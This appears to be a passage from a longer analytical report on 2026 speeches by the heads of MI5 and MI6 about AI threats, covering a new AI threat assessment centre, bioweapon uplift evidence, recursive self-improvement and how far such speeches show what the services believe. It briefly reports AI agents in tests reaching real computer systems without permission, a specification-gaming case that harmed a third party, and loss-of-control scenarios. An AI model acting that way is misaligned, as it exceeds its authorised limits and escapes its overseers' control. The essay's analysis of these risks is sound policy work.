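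The sensible division of work would be for AISI to test models and for MI5 to help investigate suspicious incidents in Britain, using a small team until there is more to investigate. McCallum didn't propose this in 2025. A year later he was more specific, spoke about AI in stronger terms and announced a new centre to assess the threat.

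## MI5's October 2026 speech and its AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum gave his next annual threat update at Thames House on 13 October 2026. He spoke about AI with fewer reservations than a year earlier, gave more weight to bioweapons than to any other misuse, and mentioned the alignment problem by name. He also announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which is supposed to give the government one agreed view of the dangers. He offered few examples, so the evidence for most of his AI claims has to come from elsewhere.

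### From cyber attacks to the alignment problem

He introduced the subject by saying that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and had learned to judge soberly how credible and urgent they were. "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation," he added, according to Rediff. He then described the ways people misuse AI, starting with what was already happening.

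McCallum said AI was "already supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". Some summaries left out the defenders. Rediff quoted the remark in full but summarised it as AI supercharging the country's "cybersecurity challenges". *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, described AI as supercharging the threats themselves. But intensifying the contest doesn't necessarily favour attackers, and McCallum didn't say which side was gaining.

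He then said that AI "can produce" propaganda tailored to the individual, a claim about what the technology can do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith gives a real case of AI propaganda. After the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, Islamic State supporters broadcast a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues. The bulletin was for a general audience, so it shows that extremists use AI for propaganda but not that they tailor it to individuals.

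His claim about terrorists was more definite. He said "we've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, with AI-enabled drones "adding a new twist". He gave no number and described no case, and "seeking to" leaves open whether AI helped them. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported that suspects were "using" AI, including with drones. McCallum may have meant that the suspects used AI with drones, or he may have been describing drones as a separate development.

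The last misuse he discussed was bioweapons, which he said were "not yet realised" but were "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". He then turned to "the potential risks posed by AI itself".

This order runs roughly from the present to the most speculative, so it isn't a ranking by severity. McCallum compared bioweapons only with other kinds of misuse and didn't say whether they worried him more than the alignment problem. Reuters limited that comparison to misuse in its summary, carried by NDTV. LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) omits the limit and says that AI poses "the greatest concern" in its potential to affect bioweapons. It also describes the threat as "not yet fully realised", and the added "fully" wrongly suggests that part of it had already happened.

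### How his wording changed in a year

The table compares the main AI statements from the two speeches. The 2025 wording comes from The Independent and the Hull & Humber Chamber, and the 2026 wording from LBC and Rediff.

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers | States use AI to "sharpen their cyber attacks" | AI is "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders |
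| Terrorists | They "already try to harness AI" | "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" |
| Weapons | Weapons research is one item in a list of terrorist uses | Bioweapons get the "greatest weight" of any misuse |
| AI itself | "Potential future risks" from systems that "may evade human oversight and control" | "Potential risks posed by AI itself", or "the alignment problem" |
| Why AI itself could be dangerous | It could do harm without meaning to | People have never faced "an actor which is smarter than we are" |
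| Hype | "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" | "I'm not easy to alarm" |
| What the services are doing | "Thinking deeply" | Running a centre to "separate the bluster from the realities" |

His statements about misuse became firmer. He had previously said that terrorists try to use AI, and now he said that MI5 had caught some doing so. When discussing AI itself, he dropped the word "future" but kept "potential". The sentence "These risks are real" seems to have come right after the one on bioweapons, so it probably referred to misuse.

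The passage on AI itself also became less specific in one way. In 2025 he said a system might escape human control. In 2026 he referred to the alignment problem, a field of research that also covers systems that stay under control but do their jobs badly because they learned the wrong goal. From the later speech alone, a listener would learn that MI5 takes the problem seriously, but not much about what MI5 expects to see.

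His remark that human history gives "no experience" of a smarter actor isn't a forecast either, since it would be true even if nobody ever built one. The historical claim is defensible, though he put it "at its simplest". Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but only at chess. Governments and large companies can work out things that no single person could, but they consist of people, whose motives others roughly understand and who disagree, leak information and resign. An AI system better than people at most kinds of thinking would be new, as he said.

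That weakens his appeal to his own experience. Thirty years of assessing threats is a good reason to trust his judgement about a bomb plot, because he has seen many real plots and many false alarms, but a much weaker one when he is judging a kind of actor nobody has faced. In 2025 he mentioned hype to limit his own claims. A year later he used his reputation for calm to support them, and that reputation deserves more weight when he talks about terrorists than when he talks about alignment.

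### The incidents between the two speeches

When McCallum warned in 2025 about AI that might evade control, the evidence came from laboratory tests. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems without permission. The case that Gkoutzis of Imperial College called "specification gaming" harmed a third party.

These incidents fit the 2025 wording better than the 2026 wording. The agents went beyond the limits set for them, but they didn't have to be smarter than people in general to do so. They needed hacking skill and test environments with gaps. The conditions were also unusual, because researchers had given the agents hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards. So the incidents are good evidence that an agent can get out of a badly sealed test, but weaker evidence of how the same model behaves when an ordinary company uses it.

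McCallum does not mention any of this in the long quotations in LBC or the Reuters summary in NDTV. If he left it out, he omitted the strongest public evidence for his warning. He may have wanted to avoid criticising companies whose help the government needs, or to avoid an argument about whether a test counts as a real escape. The word "potential" was by then a little out of date, because agents had already gone where nobody had allowed them to go. A loss of control that lasts or does harm on a large scale was still only potential.

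He said the speed of change worried him. According to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, relaying a report by Politico, MI5 has specialist units that study how Britain's adversaries might act over the next five years, and they have found that AI is shortening those timescales. He saw it as his job to make MI5 change faster than people normally like to.

His remedies suit misuse better than they suit the alignment problem. Rediff quotes him as saying that part of the answer is "retaining the capability edge against those who mean the UK harm", and that "we must stay ahead" as adversaries try to harness AI. This makes sense against a hostile state, but it could backfire against a system that pursues the wrong goal, because a service trying to stay ahead has a reason to adopt more powerful AI before anyone understands it well. He may have thought staying ahead was worth that risk, but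 the published passages don't show him weighing it.

He also said MI5 would make resilience one of its main tasks, alongside countering terrorism and state threats. According to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, this covers protecting critical infrastructure, countering "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape what a population thinks) and dealing with threats from technology. A power company that can recover quickly from an intrusion is better off whether the intruder is a Russian officer or a program that nobody is directing.

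### Two different bioweapons risks

McCallum explained his concern about bioweapons when he took questions. He said many terrorists "would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons and had wanted them since al-Qaida planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, but getting them "hasn't been easy". If AI made it easier, MI5 would face a kind of threat it knows well, which may be part of why he gave the risk such weight.

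McCallum described two separate risks: that AI could spread "dangerous knowledge" and that it could generate "novel pathogens not previously seen". A Reuters summary published by NDTV combined them into a fear of "terrorists developing bioweapons or even creating new pathogens". In the remarks LBC quoted, however, he did not attribute the second risk to terrorists or anyone else.

The difference matters because the two would probably involve different people and require different defences. An unskilled extremist could ask a chatbot to explain what specialists already know. A design for a new pathogen would be of little use to him, since somebody would have to judge whether it was worth trying, produce it and test it. A state programme or a rogue scientist is more likely to manage that. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions helps against the extremist, and so do controls based on lists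 of known dangerous organisms, though those lists are less useful against a new organism.

The best direct evidence on the first risk comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole sequence, which was not a detectable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from roughly 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely,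 to 2.6.

That is reassuring up to a point, since laboratory work is harder to do than to read about, and a chatbot can't physically do it. But only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, more than a year before McCallum spoke, and newer ones may help more. The tasks also cover only part of an attack. An attacker would still need to obtain materials without being noticed, make enough of the agent and spread it, so a benefit at one stage wouldn't help much if he failed at the next.

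A small increase in the chance of a very unlikely event can still matter if the event is bad enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that an unskilled group kills 10,000 people with a biological weapon. That is an average of ten deaths a year. The average rises to 14 if AI makes the attack 1.4 times as likely, and to 200 if AI makes it 20 times as likely. A danger that has never materialised can therefore deserve the "greatest weight", but how much weight depends on a multiplier that nobody knows well and that McCallum didn't give.

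The trial didn't test the second risk, and McCallum offered no evidence for it. According to El Balad, he said that Britain should take the possibility of new pathogens seriously and that the government was taking further steps against biological weapons, but the report doesn't list the steps. The claim that AI "could generate" a new pathogen may mean that a program could propose one on a computer or, more alarmingly, that it could produce one that works.

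He also attached a condition to the first risk, saying that people with little skill may gain capability "if these guardrails do not function as intended". Accounts differ on which guardrails he meant. The CNN article in Egypt Independent reports that he worried governments might not "enact" them effectively, which suggests laws, while El Balad describes safety controls built into AI models. His words fit the second reading better, because "function as intended" describes software more naturally than laws, though LBC doesn't quote the question he was answering.

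If he did mean controls inside the models, the condition leaves out the important case of open models. Companies can train a model to refuse requests, filter its output and close the accounts of suspicious users. But anyone can download an open model and retrain it to remove even sound guardrails, and the company can't monitor how they use it. How serious this is depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones in biology.

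On the published evidence, MI5 is sensible to watch for his first risk, and his claim that it has "not yet" materialised is consistent with the trial. The second risk is harder to assess. MI5 may have intelligence about particular groups or states that would make either risk more or less worrying, and a speech is a poor place to reveal it.

### What the new centre is for

AITAC is part of MI5 and is based at its headquarters. McCallum announced it in October, but CNA reports that MI5 launched it "this year", so it may have been operating for months. LBC names two partners, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. UA.News and El Balad, which both draw on Politico, add AISI as a third.

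McCallum said the centre will produce "all-source assessments", meaning that its analysts use every kind of information they can get, secret or public. This approach suits AI because no single body knows enough. MI5 may know that a suspect has asked a chatbot for help with a dangerous task, but its investigators can't easily tell whether the answer was any good. AISI doesn't follow suspects, but it can measure whether a model gives useful help with such tasks. The case is urgent if a model gives dangerous help and somebody is looking for it, and the two bodies would have to combine their information to establish both facts. The National Crime Agency and the NCSC can add what they know about criminals and hackers.

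El Balad reports that AITAC is the third centre of its kind in MI5, after one for terrorism and one for threats from states. The terrorism centre, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, sets the national threat level, which rose to "severe" in April 2026, meaning an attack is highly likely. A single agreed level helps people who can't read the intelligence, such as the police or the manager of a concert hall, decide how careful to be.

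AITAC would find it hard to do the same for AI. A single level would have to combine hackers, propagandists, bioweapons and systems that nobody controls, and a hospital told that the level was "severe" would not know which of them to prepare for. Terrorism analysts can also compare their judgements with a long record of plots, but no such record exists for bioweapons made with AI. It would be more useful for AITAC to judge each risk separately, with a date and a term from the probability yardstick, as the NCSC already does for cyber attacks.

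Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would study emerging trends and help Britain understand the various AI threats and decide which matter most. The government, not the centre, would decide what to do about them. Part of the centre's purpose was to stop departments from causing confusion with conflicting assessments and messages.

He had some reason to worry about this. He gave a cautious warning in October 2025, and AISI gave a much starker one two months later. The warnings don't conflict, since AISI was describing a worst case, but a minister who read both might reasonably have been unsure how worried to be.

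A joint paper can also hide disagreement. If AISI's scientists think a danger is likely and MI5's officers think it is remote, a paper that settles on "realistic possibility" describes neither view. The minister would learn more from knowing that they disagree and why. British analysts must include significant contradictory information, and this rule should help if AITAC applies it to disagreements among its own members.

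Because ministers make the decision, the analysts have less reason to slant their judgements towards a policy they would otherwise have to carry out. But the centre also has no power of its own. If AITAC concluded that a new model made bioweapons much easier to build, it could tell ministers, but someone else would have to persuade the developer, quite possibly an American company, to delay or restrict the model.

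### Whether it belongs in MI5

Reactions to the speech focused more on its other subjects. Pandith thought "creative initiatives" like AITAC made sense because the threats change so fast, but complained that McCallum had mentioned "polarising algorithms" and what they show to teenagers only in passing. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media generally use machine learning, so they too are a kind of AI, and unlike a novel pathogen they already affect millions of people. McCallum treated them as a matter of social cohesion, and it isn't clear whether AITAC will look at them.

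Adler (2026) responded more harshly in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, writing that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie" and giving the AI-enabled drones and bioweapons as examples. The comparison is a little unfair to McCallum, who had said that the use of AI for bioweapons was "not yet realised", but it shows how quickly a listener can forget such a caveat.

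There are practical reasons to put the centre in MI5, which has experience of running joint centres, staff who can handle secret intelligence, and investigators who can act quickly when an assessment points to a person. Many of the officials who would use the assessments already read the ones on terrorism and state threats.

MI5 is used to human adversaries, and so are most of AITAC's partners. The National Crime Agency pursues criminals, and the NCSC mainly deals with hackers. Of the bodies named in the reports, only AISI has made the behaviour of AI systems themselves central to its work. The centre could therefore become very good at spotting terrorists who use chatbots but pay much less attention to a model that behaves badly on its own. AISI's scientists would need real influence over what the centre studies, as well as representation there.

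MI5 also has other urgent work. Its caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, and McCallum said this work was now about equal in scale to counter-terrorism. Analysts cost less than surveillance teams, so a small centre needn't take much away from investigations. But the centre might lose its best people whenever there is a crisis elsewhere.

Secrecy is the harder problem. McCallum wanted AITAC to "separate the bluster from the realities", but much of the bluster about AI is public. A secret paper can correct a minister's false impression without correcting what newspapers print. Reports of the launch give no indication of whether the centre will publish anything, and no figures for its staff or budget.

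They also don't explain what access AITAC will have to AI models. It might test unreleased models itself, rely on AISI's results, or have only what companies publish. An assessment based on a developer's own account of its model would deserve less confidence than one based on independent tests, so readers inside government would need to know which they had. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has published dated forecasts about AI without revealing its sources. If AITAC did the same for bioweapons and loss of control, outsiders could check within a few years how good its judgement was.

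## MI6's December 2026 speech on AI risk in Doha

McCallum did not indicate in his October speech how soon AI itself might become dangerous. Less than eight weeks later, on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli described recursive self-improvement as "imminent" at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. These were her second public remarks as Chief of MI6, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). The public evidence supports the weaker claim that AI was speeding up AI research considerably but people were still directing it.

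### Disruption now, catastrophe perhaps later

Metreweli said people were already using AI "to accelerate conflict and drive mistrust", despite its "incredible life-enhancing potential", as Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reported. Her main example was Russia. She expected more "cognitive warfare" as Moscow spent far more on misinformation and AI made it easier to manipulate many individuals. She said Russian media had that week spread a completely fake story about a call between Andy Burnham and the French President, Emmanuel Macron. News outlets don't quote her as saying that anyone used AI to create the story, and a hoax of this kind could be made without it.

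She also told her audience to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption", since defenders were racing to patch vulnerabilities that AI had found. In late November, an attack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators were still at work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* omitted the caveat and called the attack "AI-fuelled".

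Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The comparison is useful because the NCSC's annual figures don't include such a count, but press reports of it give no totals. His statement would be true if there had been five attacks in the six months and six in November, or 500 and 600. Some of the increase may also have come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

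Metreweli's gravest warning was about "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" that MI6 was tracking with its partners. She said AI might help people obtain chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that secures things like bank payments. News outlets transcribed the weapons passage differently. In Al-Monitor's version, AI might accelerate "access to or the development of" them, which covers both spreading existing knowledge and creating something new, as McCallum's answers on bioweapons did. Cyprus Mail has "access to the development of", which makes the distinction unclear. Neither version includes a probability, and MI6 could be "tracking" a risk without having found anyone close to causing it.

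### What "imminent" could mean

In her sentence about AI itself, the head of MI6 said that with "imminent recursive self-improvement", there must be mechanisms to stop AI capabilities surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She treated the imminence as settled and went straight to what people should do about it. She gave no date, and "imminent" isn't a term on the probability yardstick.

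Whether she was right depends on what she meant by recursive self-improvement. Some AI companies count any use of AI to improve AI, while others mean AI that does the whole job alone, as Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains. An OpenAI employee separates "weak" from "strong" recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology plays an important part in making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Weak recursion in AI has been going on for years, so it can't be imminent. Metreweli was worried about losing control, so she presumably meant strong recursion or something close to it.

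The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

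Estimates of the speed-up had been rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that about six weeks earlier Anthropic's figure had been at least 1.5 times. Anthropic later published 1.7, and METR got 1.9 from the company's index of test scores. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so the rise doesn't show that research sped up that much in a few weeks.

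There are reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder ones, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

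Another objection concerns computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But Hyperdimensional says companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to run the models that write code and analyse experiments. If that is right, part of the acceleration depends on spending that can't grow at that rate forever.

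The study found no strong recursion. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

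Research can also be autonomous or accelerating without being both. In an invented example, each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the last, successive generations take 12, 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even with no humans involved. If each takes only 1.2 times as much work, they take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, so progress speeds up even with people supervising every step. A doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't establish that the process can keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the study.

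Anthropic had used nearly the same word as Metreweli. In documents for its planned share offering, which Hyperdimensional quotes, it disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is a tentative claim about the speed of progress. Metreweli said MI6 was "with the labs", so she may have picked up the word from conversations about acceleration, though this is a guess.

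Forecasts of full autonomy vary widely. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to create its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. It also predicts that progress will be limited at first, because developing a model involves jobs as different as designing algorithms and negotiating for undigitised scientific papers. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. "Imminent" fits the shortest of these forecasts but is too strong for the others.

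The British government's own specialists were more careful. Burnham had quoted a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Metreweli's wording five days later was close to AISI's:

| | How near recursive self-improvement is | Whether people can keep control |
|---|---|---|
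| AISI's letter | It "has come a lot closer in recent months" | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace oversight and control |
| Burnham, 30 November | The world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point" | Humans "must always retain control" |
| Metreweli, 5 December | It is "imminent" | Mechanisms must stop capabilities surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them" |

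AISI used "highly uncertain" to describe the danger that capabilities would advance faster than control. Metreweli expressed no such doubt in the words quoted, and "imminent" is stronger than "a lot closer". MI6 may have secret information that justifies the stronger word, but Metreweli didn't claim to have any. It would have been more accurate to say that AI might soon be able to develop its own successors and that nobody knows when.

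Her case for acting now doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Even a one in five chance within two years would be a good reason to start work, because international agreements take a long time to negotiate. But the timing affects which remedies make sense. If strong recursion were only months away, an agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027 could come too late.

### The government's plan and her requests

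That summit was central to the government's plan. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of leading industrial and developing economies, and Burnham wanted its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act, and proposed four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and the public can trust that AI serves good purposes. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

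On 4 December, the day before the Doha speech, King Charles presented ten principles for responsible AI at Buckingham Palace. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them. The principles include human control and recognise "potential existential risks", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped organise the discussions, said the principles were not a proposal for a regulatory system, as Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported.

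Metreweli praised both initiatives and made similar requests. She urged developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions. She said Britain would use the G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good". She argued that no country could make AI safe alone, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

Metreweli's request for laboratories to open themselves to testing, as the press reported it, doesn't specify what that would involve. A government tester might need to see a model before release, watch how the company uses it internally, or be free to publish bad results. In September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. METR did have access to Anthropic's internal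 data from August to October, but the company could censor the published report.

Keeping people involved in key decisions is also hard. A manager who approves an AI-designed training run she can't check is involved only formally. Espionage is another problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems. A hostile intelligence service would obviously want to do that, but the news reports don't quote Metreweli on it.

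More surprisingly, Metreweli said China's government had "a valuable voice" in managing AI and that Britain had to work with it to ensure that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". Human agency had also been the theme of her first speech as Chief. She called for crisis hotlines between China and the West, according to LBC's *MI6 chief calls on Britain to 'buckle up'*. Only two months earlier, MI5 had accused a Chinese institute of funding British academics' work, including on AI, to help Chinese intelligence.

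The two positions are compatible. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while spying on each other intensively. If an AI agent that nobody was directing broke into a Chinese power company, a hotline might help British officials persuade Beijing that they hadn't ordered it. Testing each other's models would be much harder, because testers who look closely enough to find dangers may also learn how the models work.

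### Threat assessment or advocacy

Some of Metreweli's speech covered ordinary subjects for an intelligence service, such as Russia's spending on misinformation and the search for signs of new weapons. But she also openly promoted the G20 agreement and the demands on developers, which are government policy. MI6 works under ministers, so its Chief's support for their policy is unsurprising.

McCallum had been more careful about this boundary in October, when he said the government would decide how to respond to the assessments of MI5's new AI centre. He had taken policy positions before, though, arguing in 2021 for a new law against state threats and for access to encrypted messages under warrant. Those powers would help the authorities investigate threats, a subject on which he had direct experience. Metreweli, by contrast, was recommending how private companies should behave and what other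 governments should agree to, subjects on which an intelligence chief has less claim to special expertise.

In her least neutral remark, she said Burnham and the King both recognised that regulation would "lag the exponential development of this technology", so people shouldn't "wait to be compelled" but should develop "an adaptive moral framework". Regulation probably will lag, but that could equally be a reason to start legislating sooner. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that AI laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

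Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more open to mandatory rules than Metreweli was in the published extracts. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki argued voluntary commitments might not be enough and company safety policies could eventually need to become widely mandated standards. Downing Street asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, but its announcement included no law requiring them to accept testing. Metreweli's preference for moral commitments therefore suited the policy ministers had chosen.

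There is a good argument for her speaking up anyway. Foreign leaders may take a warning from the head of MI6 more seriously than one from a technology minister, and a warning without any recommendation would leave them unsure what to do. But speaking up also makes her factual claims harder to separate from the campaign. Burnham based his warning on AISI's letter and conversations with AI companies. If Metreweli drew on the same letter, as her wording suggests, her speech adds little independent evidence that his warning was right.

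### How the press reported it

The immediate coverage mostly repeated the speech. ABC News and Cyprus Mail included no response from the Chinese government or an AI company. LBC's headline referred to "'potentially catastrophic' AI threats from Russia", combining two separate parts of the speech. In the quoted passages, she linked Russia to manipulation but didn't name it when she discussed catastrophic risks.

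LBC also reported a much bleaker warning from the same day by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Anthropic investor. He expected "human extinction in the next few years" if nobody acted to stop AI from exceeding human control, and called for a moratorium on further training of AI models. He wasn't responding to Metreweli, who neither predicted extinction nor called for a pause in the published extracts of her speech. But a moratorium, which governments could in principle impose quickly, fits the word "imminent" better than an agreement due in eleven months.

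## How far a speech shows what a service believes

When Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent", she may have been summarising MI6's secret reports, repeating AISI's letter or using a word she had heard at an AI company. Her audience in Doha had no way to tell. The same is true of much of what the chiefs have said about AI. A speech could be a cautious summary of what the service's analysts have concluded in secret, or public relations meant to help the service gain money, recruits and legal powers or to help ministers win support for a policy.

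### The case for each reading

Some of the people who listen to a threat update already know the secret intelligence, including ministers, allied services and the chief's own staff. A chief who invented a danger would quickly lose their trust, and such damage can last. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, writes that the false case for war in Iraq hurt the credibility of American intelligence agencies for decades.

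Ukraine is the best recent example supporting the first reading. From November 2021 the British and American governments warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade, and the warnings were accurate. Many people remembered Iraq and assumed this was more spin, according to Dylan and Maguire (2022) in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*.

The second reading has support from the chiefs. Mike Burgess, the Australian chief who spoke at Stanford, has said that "Threat, Trust and Team" drives his service's media work, where "Team" means recruitment. The intelligence historian Dan Lomas quotes him approvingly in *The spies make their case*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. Lomas thinks it is important that the public hears from the agencies, and calls it "misguided" to see them as a lobby that promotes stories to shape policy. But his own 2021 commentary for RUSI mentions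 that a senior MI5 officer, known only as Director K, told The Telegraph that Britain needed to overhaul the Official Secrets Act, which is lobbying even if he did it openly and had a good case.

Ministers also have a reason to want a chief's help. In a YouGov poll that RUSI cites, 58% of people had a great deal of trust or some trust in the agencies, while in 2019 the Hansard Society found that only 33% had confidence in the government. Lomas concludes that the agencies should speak for themselves, but a minister might decide that the public would receive an unpopular policy better from the head of MI6. Nilsson assumes in his study that intelligence services communicate "on behalf of governments and in line with government policy".

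A speech can be both accurate and self-serving. Dylan and Maguire distinguish between intelligence that a government believes is accurate, intelligence it has spun, and intelligence it has made up. There is no public evidence that British chiefs have made up threats from AI. Slanting is much harder to detect, because a chief can slant a speech using only true statements, for instance by spending ten minutes on a rare danger and one sentence on a common one.

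A speaker's purpose can affect how closely a speech matches what the service believes. Dylan and Maguire list four motives for using intelligence to influence people: to justify a government's own actions, to change what its partners do, to prepare people for a threat, and to expose an adversary. The NCSC's cyber forecasts are mainly meant to prepare people, and they would do that badly if they were far from the truth. In Doha, Metreweli was trying to change what other governments and AI companies do, which gave her more reason to sound certain.

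A speech can also manage what the public expects. Petersen (2019), in *Three concepts of intelligence communication*, distinguishes between raising awareness, giving advice and "co-production", in which a service enlists the public to help find threats. Petersen and Rønn (2019), in *Introducing the special issue*, explain that co-production appeals to services because people demand nearly absolute security, which no service can provide, and sharing the work makes a service's position easier to defend.

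When McCallum said "We're on the case" about AI that might evade human control, he told people that somebody was responsible for the problem without promising that MI5 could solve it. A listener could infer that MI5 didn't want to look as if it had ignored the subject, but not that it expects such an AI system to appear.

### Drafting, clearance and what secrecy removes

Little is public about who drafts a chief's speech or who has to approve it. Associated Press' *Spies Seek Help from Tech Firms Against Cyber Threats* reported in 2021 that the government had released extracts of Moore's first speech in advance, and the government did the same for Metreweli's first speech in 2025. Officials outside MI6 therefore presumably saw at least part of each text, though they may not have been able to change it. McCallum revised his 2025 speech after an attack on a Manchester synagogue two weeks before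 he gave it, so MI5 doesn't settle the wording far in advance.

Moore said in Istanbul that he had decided to speak more openly "where doing so could advance Britain's national interest". That is a sensible rule for a chief, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced account, because it would exclude a true and important fact that embarrassed Britain.

The law limits MI5 more tightly. Under the Security Service Act 1989, the Director General must ensure that MI5 discloses information only as far as necessary for its own functions, the fight against serious crime or criminal proceedings. On a strict reading, a disclosure about AI has to help MI5 protect the country, not just satisfy public curiosity.

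Secrecy keeps most of the evidence out of these speeches. In his 2025 speech McCallum said he couldn't "itemise our most recent disruptions" of Russian plots, according to the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber. There are good reasons for this secrecy. In 1927 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify a police raid. Moscow switched to stronger codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far fewer of its high-grade diplomatic messages, as Dylan and Maguire recount.

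Without the evidence, the audience has to take the conclusion on trust. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Ned Price, a US State Department spokesman, said Russia planned to use a deepfake as a pretext for war. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price said he had just delivered it, and Lee answered, "No, you made a series of allegations". The invasion supports the general warning but doesn't prove that this particular plan existed.

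Secrecy may explain why a chief gives no example, so the omission alone is not a good reason to dismiss a claim. However, secrecy is a better excuse for some AI claims than for others. If MI5 has caught a terrorist using a chatbot to plan an attack, the details could ruin a trial or expose an informant. But much of the evidence on whether AI systems evade control comes from tests that AISI and others have published, which McCallum could have cited in October 2026 without endangering anyone.

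### The Iraq dossier

In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees intelligence judgements for ministers, and included a claim that Iraqi forces could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

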